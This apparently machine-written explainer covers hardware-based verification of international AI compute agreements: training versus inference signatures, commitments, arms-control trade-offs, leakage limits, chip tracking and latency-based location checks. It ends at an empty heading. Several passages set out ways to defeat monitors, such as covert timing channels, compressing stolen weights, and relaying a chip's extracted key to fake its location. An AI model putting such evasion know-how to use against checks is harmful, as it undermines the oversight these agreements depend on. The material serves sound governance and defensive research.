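# Hardware-based verification of AI training and compute: from early checks to privacy-preserving proof

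## What would be verified, and why look at the hardware?

Hardware-based verification of AI means finding out what a party does with its AI chips by examining the chips and the equipment around them, such as network cables and power supplies. States or companies that have agreed to limit AI development could use it to confirm that the others are keeping to the agreement. It follows the model of arms control treaties such as START, under which Russia let American inspectors examine randomly chosen missiles and could in return be certain that the United States kept to the same limits. No complete system of this kind is in use for AI, and the work so far consists of research and small pilots. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), the most detailed survey of the options, concluded that many of the technologies still had to be built or stress-tested.

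### Two states and a promise not to train

Suppose two rival states agree that a list of named data centres will run finished AI models and train no new ones. State A's data centres keep running models that answer customers' questions and write their code. State B wants to be sure that the same machines are not also training a stronger model. State A is the prover, which makes claims about its own hardware, and State B is the verifier, which tests those claims. The roles swap when inspectors check State B's data centres.

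*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes the prover as a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography for a party that is willing to break a rule only if it can still appear compliant. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind published in 2022.) Under this assumption, State B needs a chance of detection high enough to deter State A from cheating, but doesn't need to make cheating impossible. A state that openly leaves the agreement is a problem for enforcement instead. Baker and colleagues point out that if a state refuses inspections, the parties could presume a violation, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation.

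The promise to run models without training them is only one of those that an agreement might contain. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, begin with the whereabouts of the chips, while Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*, from an engineering firm that builds verification equipment, concentrates on what the chips are doing. Put together with Shavit's list, the claims are roughly these:

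- The chips are where their owner says they are, and the owner has no others.
- The declared chips only run finished models. This is the claim in the example.
- The model running on them is a particular one, for instance the version that passed an agreed set of safety tests.
- A training run stays below an agreed amount of compute, meaning processing capacity counted in chips, chip-hours or arithmetic operations.
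- A training run uses agreed code and agreed data, for instance a body of text that contains no working cyberattack software.

These claims depend on one another. Even perfect evidence that every declared chip runs only finished models does little to show compliance if State A has an undeclared hall full of chips elsewhere. Baker and colleagues therefore divide verification into two tasks, showing that declared uses of compute follow the rules and showing that there are no undeclared uses, whether in known data centres or hidden ones. The claims also differ in how much of the computation the verifier has to see. An inspector can count chips without learning anything about the models on them, but checking a claim about training data tends to reveal more, and it involves the information developers guard most closely.

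Even a perfect check would establish only that a party had followed the rule as written. Baker and colleagues leave to others the separate question of whether a model trained with fewer than a given number of operations is safe.

### What the chips do in training and in inference

A present-day language model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, together with code that specifies how to combine them with an input. Training is the computation that sets the weights. It runs in a loop:

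1. The chips take a batch of examples, such as passages of text, and divide it among themselves.
2. Each chip runs its share through the model and compares the model's predictions with what the text really contains. A single number, the loss, measures how far off the predictions were.
3. The chip works backwards through the calculation to find out, for each weight, how the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The resulting list of values is the gradient, and it has one value for every weight in the model.
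4. The chips exchange their gradients and average them.
5. Every weight moves a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. The rule in its simplest form is *new weight = old weight − step size × gradient*. With a weight of 0.50, a gradient of 2 and a step size of 0.01, the new weight is 0.48.

The loop then repeats with the next batch. According to Shavit, a large training run in 2023 used hundreds or thousands of chips for weeks or months and made thousands or millions of these updates.

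Inference is the use of a finished model. Software splits a prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, each with its own number. The chips run the tokens forward through the model to produce one more token, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. The weights don't change, so there is no loss to compute and there are no gradients to exchange. Most chips that can do inference can also do training, so their presence in a building doesn't show which they are being used for.

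Training and inference produce different network traffic. A large AI data centre has two networks. The frontend network connects the machines with the outside world and carries prompts in and answers out. The backend network connects chips in different racks with each other and carries the gradients during training. Engineers also call frontend traffic north-south and backend traffic east-west. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) uses these terms in its design for a device that records what enters and leaves a data centre. Inference also uses the backend, because large models are spread over many chips that have to pass intermediate results to each other. Backend traffic alone therefore doesn't show that training is taking place, and a verifier has to look at its amount or content.

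A model with 100 billion weights has a gradient of 100 billion values, so at two bytes per value, each exchange of the gradient transfers 200 gigabytes. An answer of 1,000 tokens, at four bytes per token, takes up four kilobytes. Over a link of 100 gigabits per second, which *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* gives as typical for the edge of a data centre, the answer takes less than a millionth of a second to send and the gradient takes 16 seconds. At that speed, the transfers for a million updates would take about half a year. Developers can compress gradients or exchange them less often, so these figures describe a tendency rather than a firm barrier. Even so, the *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, identifies the need for fast links between groups of chips as a distinguishing feature of large-scale training.

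### Hashes and commitments

Many verification schemes require State A to hand over a record without revealing its contents. The standard tool for this is the hash, a short fingerprint that a fixed mathematical procedure computes from a file of any length. SHA-256, a widely used procedure, turns the word "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into a completely different string that begins 185f8db3. The same input always gives the same hash. With a sound procedure, nobody can feasibly work back from the hash to an unknown file, or construct a second file with the same hash.

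This lets someone commit to a record now and reveal it later. Suppose State A records in March that a certain job used 2,000 chips, and sends State B only the hash of that record. In June, State B asks to see the record, hashes it, and compares the two hashes. If anybody has changed 2,000 to 1,000 in the meantime, the hashes won't match. But State B could have learned the number in March by hashing every plausible number of chips until one matched. To prevent this, State A adds a long random string to the record before hashing it, and discloses the string with the record in June.

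A commitment of this kind proves only that the record has not changed since March. State A can commit to a false record as easily as a true one, so the harder part of verification is showing that the committed record matches what the chips physically did.

### Why compute is the usual point of checking

State B worries about State A's models, so it might prefer to examine them directly. But researchers cannot yet look inside a model and reliably demonstrate its properties to someone else, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. Data and algorithms are also hard to track, because anyone can copy them in moments without leaving a trace.

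Compute is different in several ways that the Board sets out. Frontier developers cannot do without it, and the amount they use for training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Large clusters are physical installations that use a lot of resources, which makes them easier to find than a dataset. Inspectors can also count compute, and an agreement can set its limit in operations. For example, ten thousand chips that each perform up to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, working at 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, perform about 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The supply is also concentrated, with a single company, TSMC, manufacturing about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips.

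A chip count cannot distinguish good uses from bad ones. Shavit compares this to uranium enrichment, where the same type of centrifuge can make reactor fuel or, if it runs longer and in another configuration, material for a bomb. Two training runs with quite different purposes may likewise use identical hardware and differ only in code and data. A chip count gives an upper limit on what State A could have trained, but State B needs some evidence from the machines while they run to learn what State A did train, or that it trained nothing.

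Self-reporting would be the cheapest source of such evidence, and governments already rely on it. The Board notes that rules in the European Union, the United States and China require developers to document and report what their systems can do. This can work tolerably well inside one country, where a regulator can use courts and penalties, but State B has neither. The logs it receives come from software on machines that State A's administrators control, and an administrator who can start a secret training job can also delete the record of it. In the Board's view, self-reporting does not replace outside oversight. Hardware-based methods use evidence that is harder to rewrite afterwards, such as the electricity a rack drew, the data that crossed a cable, or a statement that a chip signed with a secret key built into it. A determined state can attack all of these too, but it has to do so physically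 or in advance, and the attempt may leave traces.

Verification can rely on people as well as hardware. Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification. Three are technical (security features inside the chips, taps on the network, and sensors for quantities such as power), and three depend on people (whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies). The human layers need little new technology and could start sooner. But nobody knows how well they would work against a small, loyal group of conspirators, which is a large part of the argument for developing the technical layers.

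The case for monitoring compute holds only while the most dangerous models need large training runs, and Shavit acknowledged that researchers disagree about this. Small models and modest retraining of existing ones escape this kind of monitoring altogether. So do copies of finished weights, which can run on consumer graphics cards. Scher and Thiergart add that more efficient algorithms, and methods for spreading one training run over many sites, make it steadily harder to say which facilities are too small to matter. The experts whom the UN Scientific Advisory Board consulted disagreed widely about whether hardware checks between hostile states can work at all. The optimists thought reaching production at scale would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the pessimists thought it impossible.

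### From verifiable claims to "pacing"

Amodo dates the beginning of the field to *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, a paper published in 2020, a month before OpenAI's language model GPT-3. In it, Miles Brundage, Shahar Avin and a large group of colleagues from companies, universities and think tanks asked how developers could make claims that outsiders can check, and called for expertise from computer security, hardware and cryptography to make this possible.

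Shavit's 2023 proposal applied this thinking to large training runs with a three-part design. Software built into each chip would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights in the chip's memory and log its hash. The developer would keep a transcript of every training run, including the data, settings and intermediate versions of the weights, so that both sides could later confirm that the transcript leads to the logged snapshot. Governments would track chips through the supply chain so that nobody could build up an unrecorded stock. State B could then check that no forbidden run took place by accounting for what State A's chips did and looking for any activity left unexplained. State B would need to inspect only a sample of the chips. If 1 per cent of them had taken part in a forbidden run, a random sample of 300 would miss all of those only about one time in twenty. Shavit presented the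 design as a set of open problems rather than a finished system, and many later proposals try to solve one or another of those problems.

For some years this remained a specialist concern. On 28 July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies published a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, that progress could then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress", and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. An early version of the page lists 1,171 signatories, and the total later passed 1,300. They include Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta's chief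 scientist Shengjia Zhao, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety and alignment work at Google. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the request as companies, in statements that the blogger Zvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He also cited Andrew Trask's count, which put the signatories at about 4 per cent of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, though senior people signed at a much higher rate.

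The signatories did not ask for a slowdown at that point. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause but wanted to have the option (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement does not use the word "verification", but others brought it into the discussion. Amodo presented verification technology as the way the United States and China could pace development without trusting each other. The think tank IFP, which found the term "pacing" vague, recommended in August that government and industry set up a joint consortium for verification and build one fully verifiable data centre.

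Events then moved faster than the development of verification tools. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that within nine hours on 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development. The industry's proposals for doing this rely on companies collaborating and, to some extent, on regulation, and Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the profit motive and resistance from President Trump among the obstacles.

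## Why does checking more usually mean revealing more?

If State A let State B's engineers examine every machine in its data centres whenever they liked, State B would soon know whether anyone was training a model there. It would also learn how State A's models work, what people ask them, and how best to attack the buildings. State A might therefore refuse even if it had kept its promises. Arms control negotiators have faced this problem for about a century.

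### Why inspections can sink a deal

Weapons are expensive, so two rivals could usually both gain by agreeing to buy fewer. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that they rarely do because inspections are themselves dangerous. Fear of secret cheating doesn't fully explain it, since a state can prove its compliance by letting the other side inspect. But an inspector who confirms that a base holds no banned missiles also learns the layout of the base.

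In their model, one state might arm in secret and another state watches it. For a deal to hold, the watcher must have a good enough chance of noticing a violation. Leaving out a small discount for delay, cheating doesn't pay if

*[λ + τ(1 − λ)] × S ≥ λ × G − k*

Here λ is the chance that a round of secret arming succeeds, and τ is the chance that the watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the state can receive under the deal for complying, G is what it gains if it gets the weapon, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the reward a cheater can expect to lose, and the right side is its expected net gain. With S = 10, k = 1, λ = 10 per cent and G = 40, the watcher needs at least a 22 per cent chance of noticing. If the weapon is worth twice as much (G = 80), the figure rises to 67 per cent.

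This sets a minimum level of openness. There is also a maximum, because a watcher that learns too much would rather attack or build up its own arms than keep to the deal. If the minimum is above the maximum, no deal is possible. But if openness gives the watcher no military advantage, a deal is always possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and detection never has to be perfect. A check that reveals less can therefore make a deal possible when a more sensitive detector could not.

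Iraq is the starkest of the historical cases. It had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at presidential palaces and sites of the Special Security Office. That office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and protecting Saddam Hussein, whom the United States was trying to overthrow. The CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams. American officials nevertheless took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons. The rule that Baker and colleagues borrow from nuclear non-proliferation, to presume a violation when a state refuses inspection, would have led to the wrong conclusion about Iraq.

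Coe and Vaynman support their theory with case studies, which cannot measure how often the trade-off decided the outcome. Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks at home are hard to satisfy because a state cannot safely accept the inspections that would reassure them.

### How far the argument fits AI

Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not aircraft. Shipyards built battleships in the open over several years, so spies could count them and the treaties needed no inspections. Aircraft factories could switch from civilian planes to bombers, and only inspectors on site could have told which they were building. Britain resisted such inspections because they would have revealed the "bareness of the cupboard", as the head of its navy described the country's depleted military stocks.

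A large data centre resembles a battleship, since it takes a long time to build and satellites can see it. The work its chips do is harder to observe, more like the output of an aircraft factory. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that satellites and spies cannot by themselves verify rules about computation, because the same hardware can run almost anything. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, states should find it easier to agree on the number of large data centres than on what runs inside them.

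The comparison with arms inspections is imperfect, though. An inspector who studies a missile may learn how to counter it, but someone who copies a model's weights has the model itself, and that loss is immediate whether or not the two states ever come into conflict. Many of the secrets also belong to companies and their customers, who are not parties to the treaty and may object even when their government is satisfied.

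States can reduce the problem by choosing where to build. Coe and Vaynman found that inspections are riskier when other secrets share the site, so Scher and Thiergart propose keeping AI data centres away from sensitive military facilities. This works less well if the armed forces themselves depend on AI. An inspector would find it useful to know where all of a military's chips are, but as Harack and colleagues point out, a military that regards its chips as part of its strength will not want a rival to know this.

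Harack and colleagues are still fairly optimistic. They say the severity of the trade-off depends on how sensitive the information is, how much the check reveals beyond the point in question, and how much the rival's spies already know. Engineers can work on the second factor. Some earlier research, including Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), judged AI verification politically infeasible, but Harack and colleagues say it did not examine privacy-preserving technology.

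### What a data-centre check could leak

Checks may expose four kinds of sensitive information to an inspector. The first is the model's weights, which would give a thief the finished model without the cost of training it. The second is algorithmic secrets, the methods behind the model, such as a better network design or a recipe for mixing training data. Many of these are short enough for a person to memorise. The third is user data, including the prompts and answers of private citizens, companies and government offices. The fourth is information about the facility's security, such as its floor plan, guard routines or software weaknesses.

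Suppose State B installs a checking device in State A's data centre. The device needs access to some secrets to do its work, and State A suspects that it contains a hidden way to send them back to State B. State A therefore shields the device and limits everything that leaves it to 1,000 bits per second.

A model with a trillion parameters (another word for weights), at one byte each, takes up 8 trillion bits. At 1,000 bits per second, it would take about 250 years to leak. But a written description of a research idea might need only 20 kilobits, which is roughly 400 words of plain text, and it would be out in 20 seconds. The gap remains at any speed, because the weights are 400 million times larger than the description:

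| Limit on outgoing data | Time to leak the weights | Time to leak the idea |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second (a fast data-centre link) | 80 seconds | 0.2 microseconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 12 days | 2.5 milliseconds |
| 1 kilobit per second | 250 years | 20 seconds |
| One yes-or-no answer per minute | 15 million years | 2 weeks |

A limit on outgoing data works by making theft too slow to be worthwhile, so it protects large files well and small ones badly. User data can be large, like a year of everyone's conversations, or very small, like a single revealing prompt from a defence ministry.

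Compression could make stealing a model's weights faster. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) reports that a thief can shrink a model 10 to 100 times further than standard practice suggests if they are willing to retrain it a little after compressing it. This would cut the 250 years to between 2.5 and 25 years, which is still slow given how quickly AI models become outdated.

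The limit of 1 kilobit per second is uncertain. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) estimates that shielding, jamming, sensors and inspections could limit hidden channels to a few kilobits per second, with parts that cost less than 1 per cent as much as the cluster. The estimate comes from three weeks of desk research, not from tests. It also concerns the opposite situation, in which the prover smuggles data past the verifier's monitors.

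The leak probably can't be reduced to zero. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* gives examples of signals that would remain even after strong defences: a sender can vary the timing or order of its messages, or ignore selected requests and blame a hardware fault. Each such signal carries very little information, but that can be enough to leak a research idea.

### Coarse and fine claims

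State B can reduce the exposure by asking for less detail, such as the total compute at a site instead of which model answered a particular request. More detailed claims generally prove more about what the chips did, but the evidence for them is more closely tied to the secrets.

| Claim | What it would prove | What the evidence could expose |
|---|---|---|
| The site has 10,000 chips | An upper limit on what the site could train | The size and location of the site |
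| Training took up less than 5 per cent of chip-hours | That little or no large-scale training took place there | How the developer divides its hardware, and when it runs experiments |
| Only approved models are running | That the site is not using an untested model | Which models are in use and when they change |
| Model M gave answer Y to request X | That this output came from the declared model | The request, the answer, the weights and the code, unless something shields them |

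The frequency of readings matters too. One monthly figure for a site reveals little, but a reading from each of 10,000 chips every second adds up to about 26 billion readings a month, and these could show when a training run started, paused or crashed.

Fine-grained claims don't replace coarse ones, because they cover only the chips that State B knows about. But coarse claims aren't always enough either. Verifying a ban on all training takes stronger evidence than verifying a cap on total compute, because the banned training may use only a small part of the site. State B then has to inspect the work closely, and the remaining option is to restrict what it learns.

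### Yes-or-no answers in nuclear arms control

American and Soviet negotiators used this approach in the talks that led to the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned a class of land-based missiles. The United States first proposed "anytime anywhere" inspections. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually concluded that they could not accept their own proposal either, because it would have given Soviet inspectors access to American stealth and radar technology. In the second round, the United States suggested access to a single production plant, with a sensor at the exit. According to Coe and Vaynman, the sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the technical details of permitted ones. Both sides knew that this system might miss some violations. Another reason for the agreement was that the Soviet leadership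 had decided its generals were exaggerating the danger of inspections.

Nuclear warheads are a harder case. Their radiation can show that they are genuine, but a detailed reading also reveals facts about their design. Weapons scientists have developed two kinds of test. An attribute check tests whether an object has a few agreed properties, such as containing more than a set mass of weapons-grade plutonium. A template check compares the object's radiation with that of a warhead both sides accept as genuine. The template check can be more specific, but someone first has to establish that the reference warhead is real, and the stored reading is itself secret.

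In both tests, an information barrier stands between the detector and the inspector. Its electronics and software take in the full reading, apply the agreed rule, and show only a green or a red light. The parties have to fix the rule beforehand, because an inspector who could keep changing the mass threshold could use ten yes-or-no answers to narrow the mass down to about a thousandth of the original range.

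An information barrier requires both sides to trust its electronics. The host fears that the device stores or transmits the full reading, and the inspector fears that a hidden switch makes it show a green light for a fake warhead. Whichever side last had the device to itself could have tampered with it. The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such equipment from 1996 to 2002, and Britain and Norway began a joint project in 2007. The usual precautions are to use simple components and open designs, and to build several identical copies from which one side picks some to use and some to take apart. Even so, no arms treaty has yet relied on an information barrier to confirm warheads.

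AI verification has one advantage over warhead verification. Two copies of a file have the same hash, so State B can recognise an approved model without seeing its weights, whereas two real warheads never give exactly the same reading. But a warhead detector can use simple, old-fashioned electronics, while a device that checks an AI chip's work may need another advanced chip, which neither side can easily inspect for hidden functions. *If you can't trust then verify* describes a monitoring scheme called the Glass Perimeter to address this difficulty. The scheme is based on the assumption that rivals probably cannot have chips they both trust, but can agree to inspect each other's equipment physically.

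### Structured transparency

The AI version of the information barrier is called structured transparency. In Amodo's definition, the parties agree on a narrow set of claims that outsiders can check and withhold everything else, including model weights, training and customer data, evaluation sets and unrelated infrastructure details. For example, State B might learn each week only that all the traffic it sampled came from approved models.

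Harack and colleagues describe the ideal as "verifiable confidential computing", in which a party proves that all its computations followed the rules and reveals nothing else. A perfect version would remove Coe and Vaynman's trade-off. Harack and colleagues don't expect perfection, but think a few years of serious work could produce a usable approximation for data centres.

Designs differ in where they stop confidential data from leaking. In *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification*, a working paper from MIRI, the data never leaves the monitored facility, even in encrypted form, because a rival could collect encrypted files now and obtain the key later. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes rerunning samples of the work inside a sealed enclosure, or replacing the rerun with a zero-knowledge proof. *Verifying LLM Inference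 to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) suggests letting the checking server send out only its verdict, which would severely slow a theft of weights even if an attacker controlled the server.

The last row of the first table shows that even a stream of verdicts could in principle leak an idea within weeks. In practice, the attacker would have to send it through false alarms or odd delays, which State A could investigate. Coe and Vaynman note that a neutral third party could in theory see everything and report only on compliance, but both sides would have to believe that it was impartial and that no spy agency had penetrated it. The inspectors in Iraq did not meet the second condition.

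Structured transparency also requires the parties to decide in advance what to ask, so it can miss a danger that nobody thought of when they wrote the questions. Better engineering would not remove this limitation.

### Publishing the research instead

*Plan A*, released in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, instead recommends that the United States and China agree to make nearly all AI research public, so that each can see and object to what the other is doing. Checks could then no longer leak the published algorithms, because everyone would already have access to them.

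Under the *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the proposal, research data centres would keep the weights, much of the training data and a small amount of other sensitive information secret. Even their own researchers could not view the weights directly. Anyone could request the rest, including code and records of experiments. Outgoing data would be limited to about 1 megabyte per second, and a public database would hold a copy of everything that left. At that speed, sending out a trillion-parameter model would take 12 days using the whole channel. But a thief would have to disguise the weights as ordinary research material in the public database, and using 1 per cent of the channel, the theft would take more than three years. The plan thus keeps secret the information that a limit on outgoing data protects well, and discloses the rest.

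The proposal doesn't resolve the problem of user data. Separate data centres would serve customers, and customers who use AI for high-risk work, such as research relevant to engineered pandemics, would have their sessions logged. Only models behind the frontier could run without any record-keeping.

The supplement also gives rough guesses of how much algorithmic progress would leak under different arrangements. Under full openness, about 67 per cent would leak, and the rest is mostly in large datasets that stay inside. If researchers worked within a guarded boundary and only redacted reports came out, about 47 per cent would still leak, because people remember ideas when they go home. Leakage would fall to about 14 per cent only if the researchers and auditors stayed on site and sent nothing out. The group stresses that it has no security expertise. But if the guesses are roughly right, ordinary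 secrecy protects ideas much less than one would expect from how inconvenient it is.

The main drawback is that secret projects could use the published algorithms. The AI Futures Project accepts this risk because it worries more about badly informed regulation, and it would also try to slow the discovery of new algorithms. It thinks companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them, and it expects leading companies and much of the US executive branch to oppose the plan.

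*Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) assesses the proposal from Cotra's experience at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. She had just spent months gathering information from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta for a report on the risk of losing control of AI. Her team had to justify each question by its link to that risk, and could not just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. The companies could also redact their answers. She argues that with open research, outsiders could discover problems they had not known to ask about, and checking whether a company followed a rule would be almost trivial.

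Cotra nevertheless doubts that full openness will happen. Governments would have to force some of the world's most powerful companies to wipe out the value of their intellectual property, and the United States would have to give up much of its lead over China. She expects a more limited system built on outside audits, of the kind METR is developing, and thinks it could help a lot. She adds that anything short of full openness would make it harder to know whether powerful AI systems deserve trust.

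## How would anyone know that all the chips are declared?

Every check on declared data centres depends on the declaration being complete. If State A declares ten data centres and secretly runs an eleventh, better verification devices in the first ten will not reveal it.

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split the enforcement of a compute agreement into three jobs: keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding existing chips that nobody has declared. They compared eight proposals for international agreements and found that the proposals focus mostly on chips already under monitoring. They expect the search for undeclared chips to be the first of the three jobs to fail as dangerous training requires less hardware.

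### Following new chips from the factory

New chips are easier to count than old ones because so few companies can make them. TSMC dominates the advanced packaging that joins processors to memory. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make all the high-bandwidth memory, and only ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors at these companies could enter each chip in a registry when it leaves the production line, then update the entry as the chip is tested, packaged and installed in a data centre.

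Inspectors can also check the companies' records against each other. Suppose each AI chip needs eight stacks of memory. If the memory makers shipped 8.8 million stacks and the packaging plant reports one million finished chips, 800,000 stacks are unaccounted for. They may have been scrapped or be sitting in a warehouse, but they would be enough for 100,000 undeclared chips, so an inspector would ask to see them.

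In the past, companies had employees watch a production run, travel with the chips and account for every sealed crate. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* calls this expensive and open to abuse, and it is hard to do for millions of chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still think tracking new chips could work today, because in the worst case governments could halt production at the few plants involved. A factory for frontier chips would be too large and complex to build in secret.

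A state that makes its own chips would have to let inspectors into its plants. The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require any plant whose output inspectors cannot track to stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten don't work out how the United States and China would check each other's tracking. But if the tracking worked, State B would need to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement.

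### Finding the chips already sold

That first search would be large. Koopmanschap and Barten use figures from Epoch AI, a research group that counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the remaining 4.5 million to China and the rest to smaller companies and unknown owners.

State B may know who owns the chips without knowing where they are. Epoch identified the buildings for just 15 per cent of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. State B can still ask the owners to produce their chips.

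Sales records are least reliable where buyers have a reason to falsify them. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that more than 450,000 of these chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. That is about 2 per cent of Epoch's world total. The true number is uncertain because indictments and press investigations have exposed only a little over ten smuggling schemes, and researchers have to guess how many remain undiscovered.

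Feldgoise, a researcher who studies chip diversion, told Tavenner that chips often change hands several times between the designer and the final buyer, and that each sale is an opportunity to divert them. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, traced restricted Nvidia chips to China through university purchases and Southeast Asia. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* cites a Bloomberg report that more than 8,000 chips went to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of diversion. According to Caro's *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026), he told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he did believe smuggling was taking place.

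For a treaty, smuggled chips matter because a government could leave them out of its declaration without contradicting any official sales record.

Site inspections can confirm that declared chips are where they should be. Inspectors would have to check each chip in the racks individually against the registry. Otherwise State A could keep 10,000 declared chips in a hidden hall and conceal their absence by driving another 10,000 from one declared site to the next between visits. Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the visits also have to be random or at very short notice, since owners who know the date can move equipment beforehand. But inspectors can visit only places they know about or suspect.

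### Looking for heat and electricity

Chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which a data centre has to remove. Koopmanschap and Barten worked out what the cooling equipment would look like for sites of different sizes, measured in H100-equivalents (one is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100 chip). The last column below gives the time a site would need to reach 10<sup>24</sup> operations, the most the draft treaty would allow for a training run. It uses the same assumptions as the earlier example of a training run (10<sup>15</sup> operations per second for each chip, at 40 per cent of full speed).

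| Size of site | Power | What is visible outside | Time to reach the treaty limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, unusual for a building this small | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 290 days |

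Satellites can photograph the largest of these sites without State A's permission. An image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its test sample but missed all four smaller ones. Drones and aircraft would give sharper pictures, but State A can close its airspace to them.

Electricity records have a similar limit. Unlike most shops and offices, a data centre draws roughly the same power day and night, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. A steady load of 10 megawatts is visible in a utility's records, but the records don't show whether AI chips are responsible. A load of 0.1 megawatts is lost among millions of commercial customers. State B would also need the cooperation of a utility in State A.

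All this applies to sites that nobody is trying to hide. If State A disguises the cooling equipment or puts the chips inside a factory that already uses a lot of power, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the upper end would be difficult. The 10-megawatt limit comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Even so, the limit is far above what some proposals need. The draft treaty, for example, would require monitoring of clusters of 16 or more H100s.

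### Timing a chip's reply

Once a chip is in a registry, its owner can be required to keep it reachable over a network, and a verifier can then check roughly where it is without sending anyone. The verifier needs a server in a known place, and the chip needs firmware (its built-in control software) that can answer. A check has four steps:

1. The server sends the chip a challenge, a long random number that nobody could have predicted, and starts a clock.
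2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the signature.
3. The server stops the clock and uses a matching public key to confirm that this particular chip signed the number.
4. The server converts the elapsed time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 1 millisecond, the signals have covered at most 200 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within about 100 kilometres of the server. In general,

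*greatest distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2*

The chip is usually closer than this, because cables don't run straight and the network equipment and the signing take time. A radio link carries signals about one and a half times as fast as fibre, so someone who built one could put the chip up to 150 kilometres away instead of 100.

An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer than the speed of the signal allows. Suppose a chip sold to a company in Singapore is actually in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away. A round trip over fibre between the chip and a server in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds, whereas a chip in Singapore could reply in one or two. The long delay might have an innocent cause, such as a poor connection, so it would give the verifier a reason to investigate but would not prove that the chip was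 elsewhere.

According to *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), this method is much harder to fake than satellite positioning (GPS). It is much less precise, but still precise enough to help enforce export controls.

The check reveals which chip answered, that it was switched on, and its approximate location, but nothing about the model, the data or the user. This protects the owner's secrets, but the verifier can't tell from it who is using the chip or for what. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* objects that a chip in Singapore could be serving an American company's customers or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

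The method also depends on the key staying secret. Someone who extracted it could put it in an ordinary computer near the server and have that computer answer on the chip's behalf while the chip itself went elsewhere. If a registered chip stops answering, State B knows that it is broken, switched off or somewhere it shouldn't be. But the server can only challenge chips in the registry, so the method can't detect a chip that was never registered.

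### What the CSET study found

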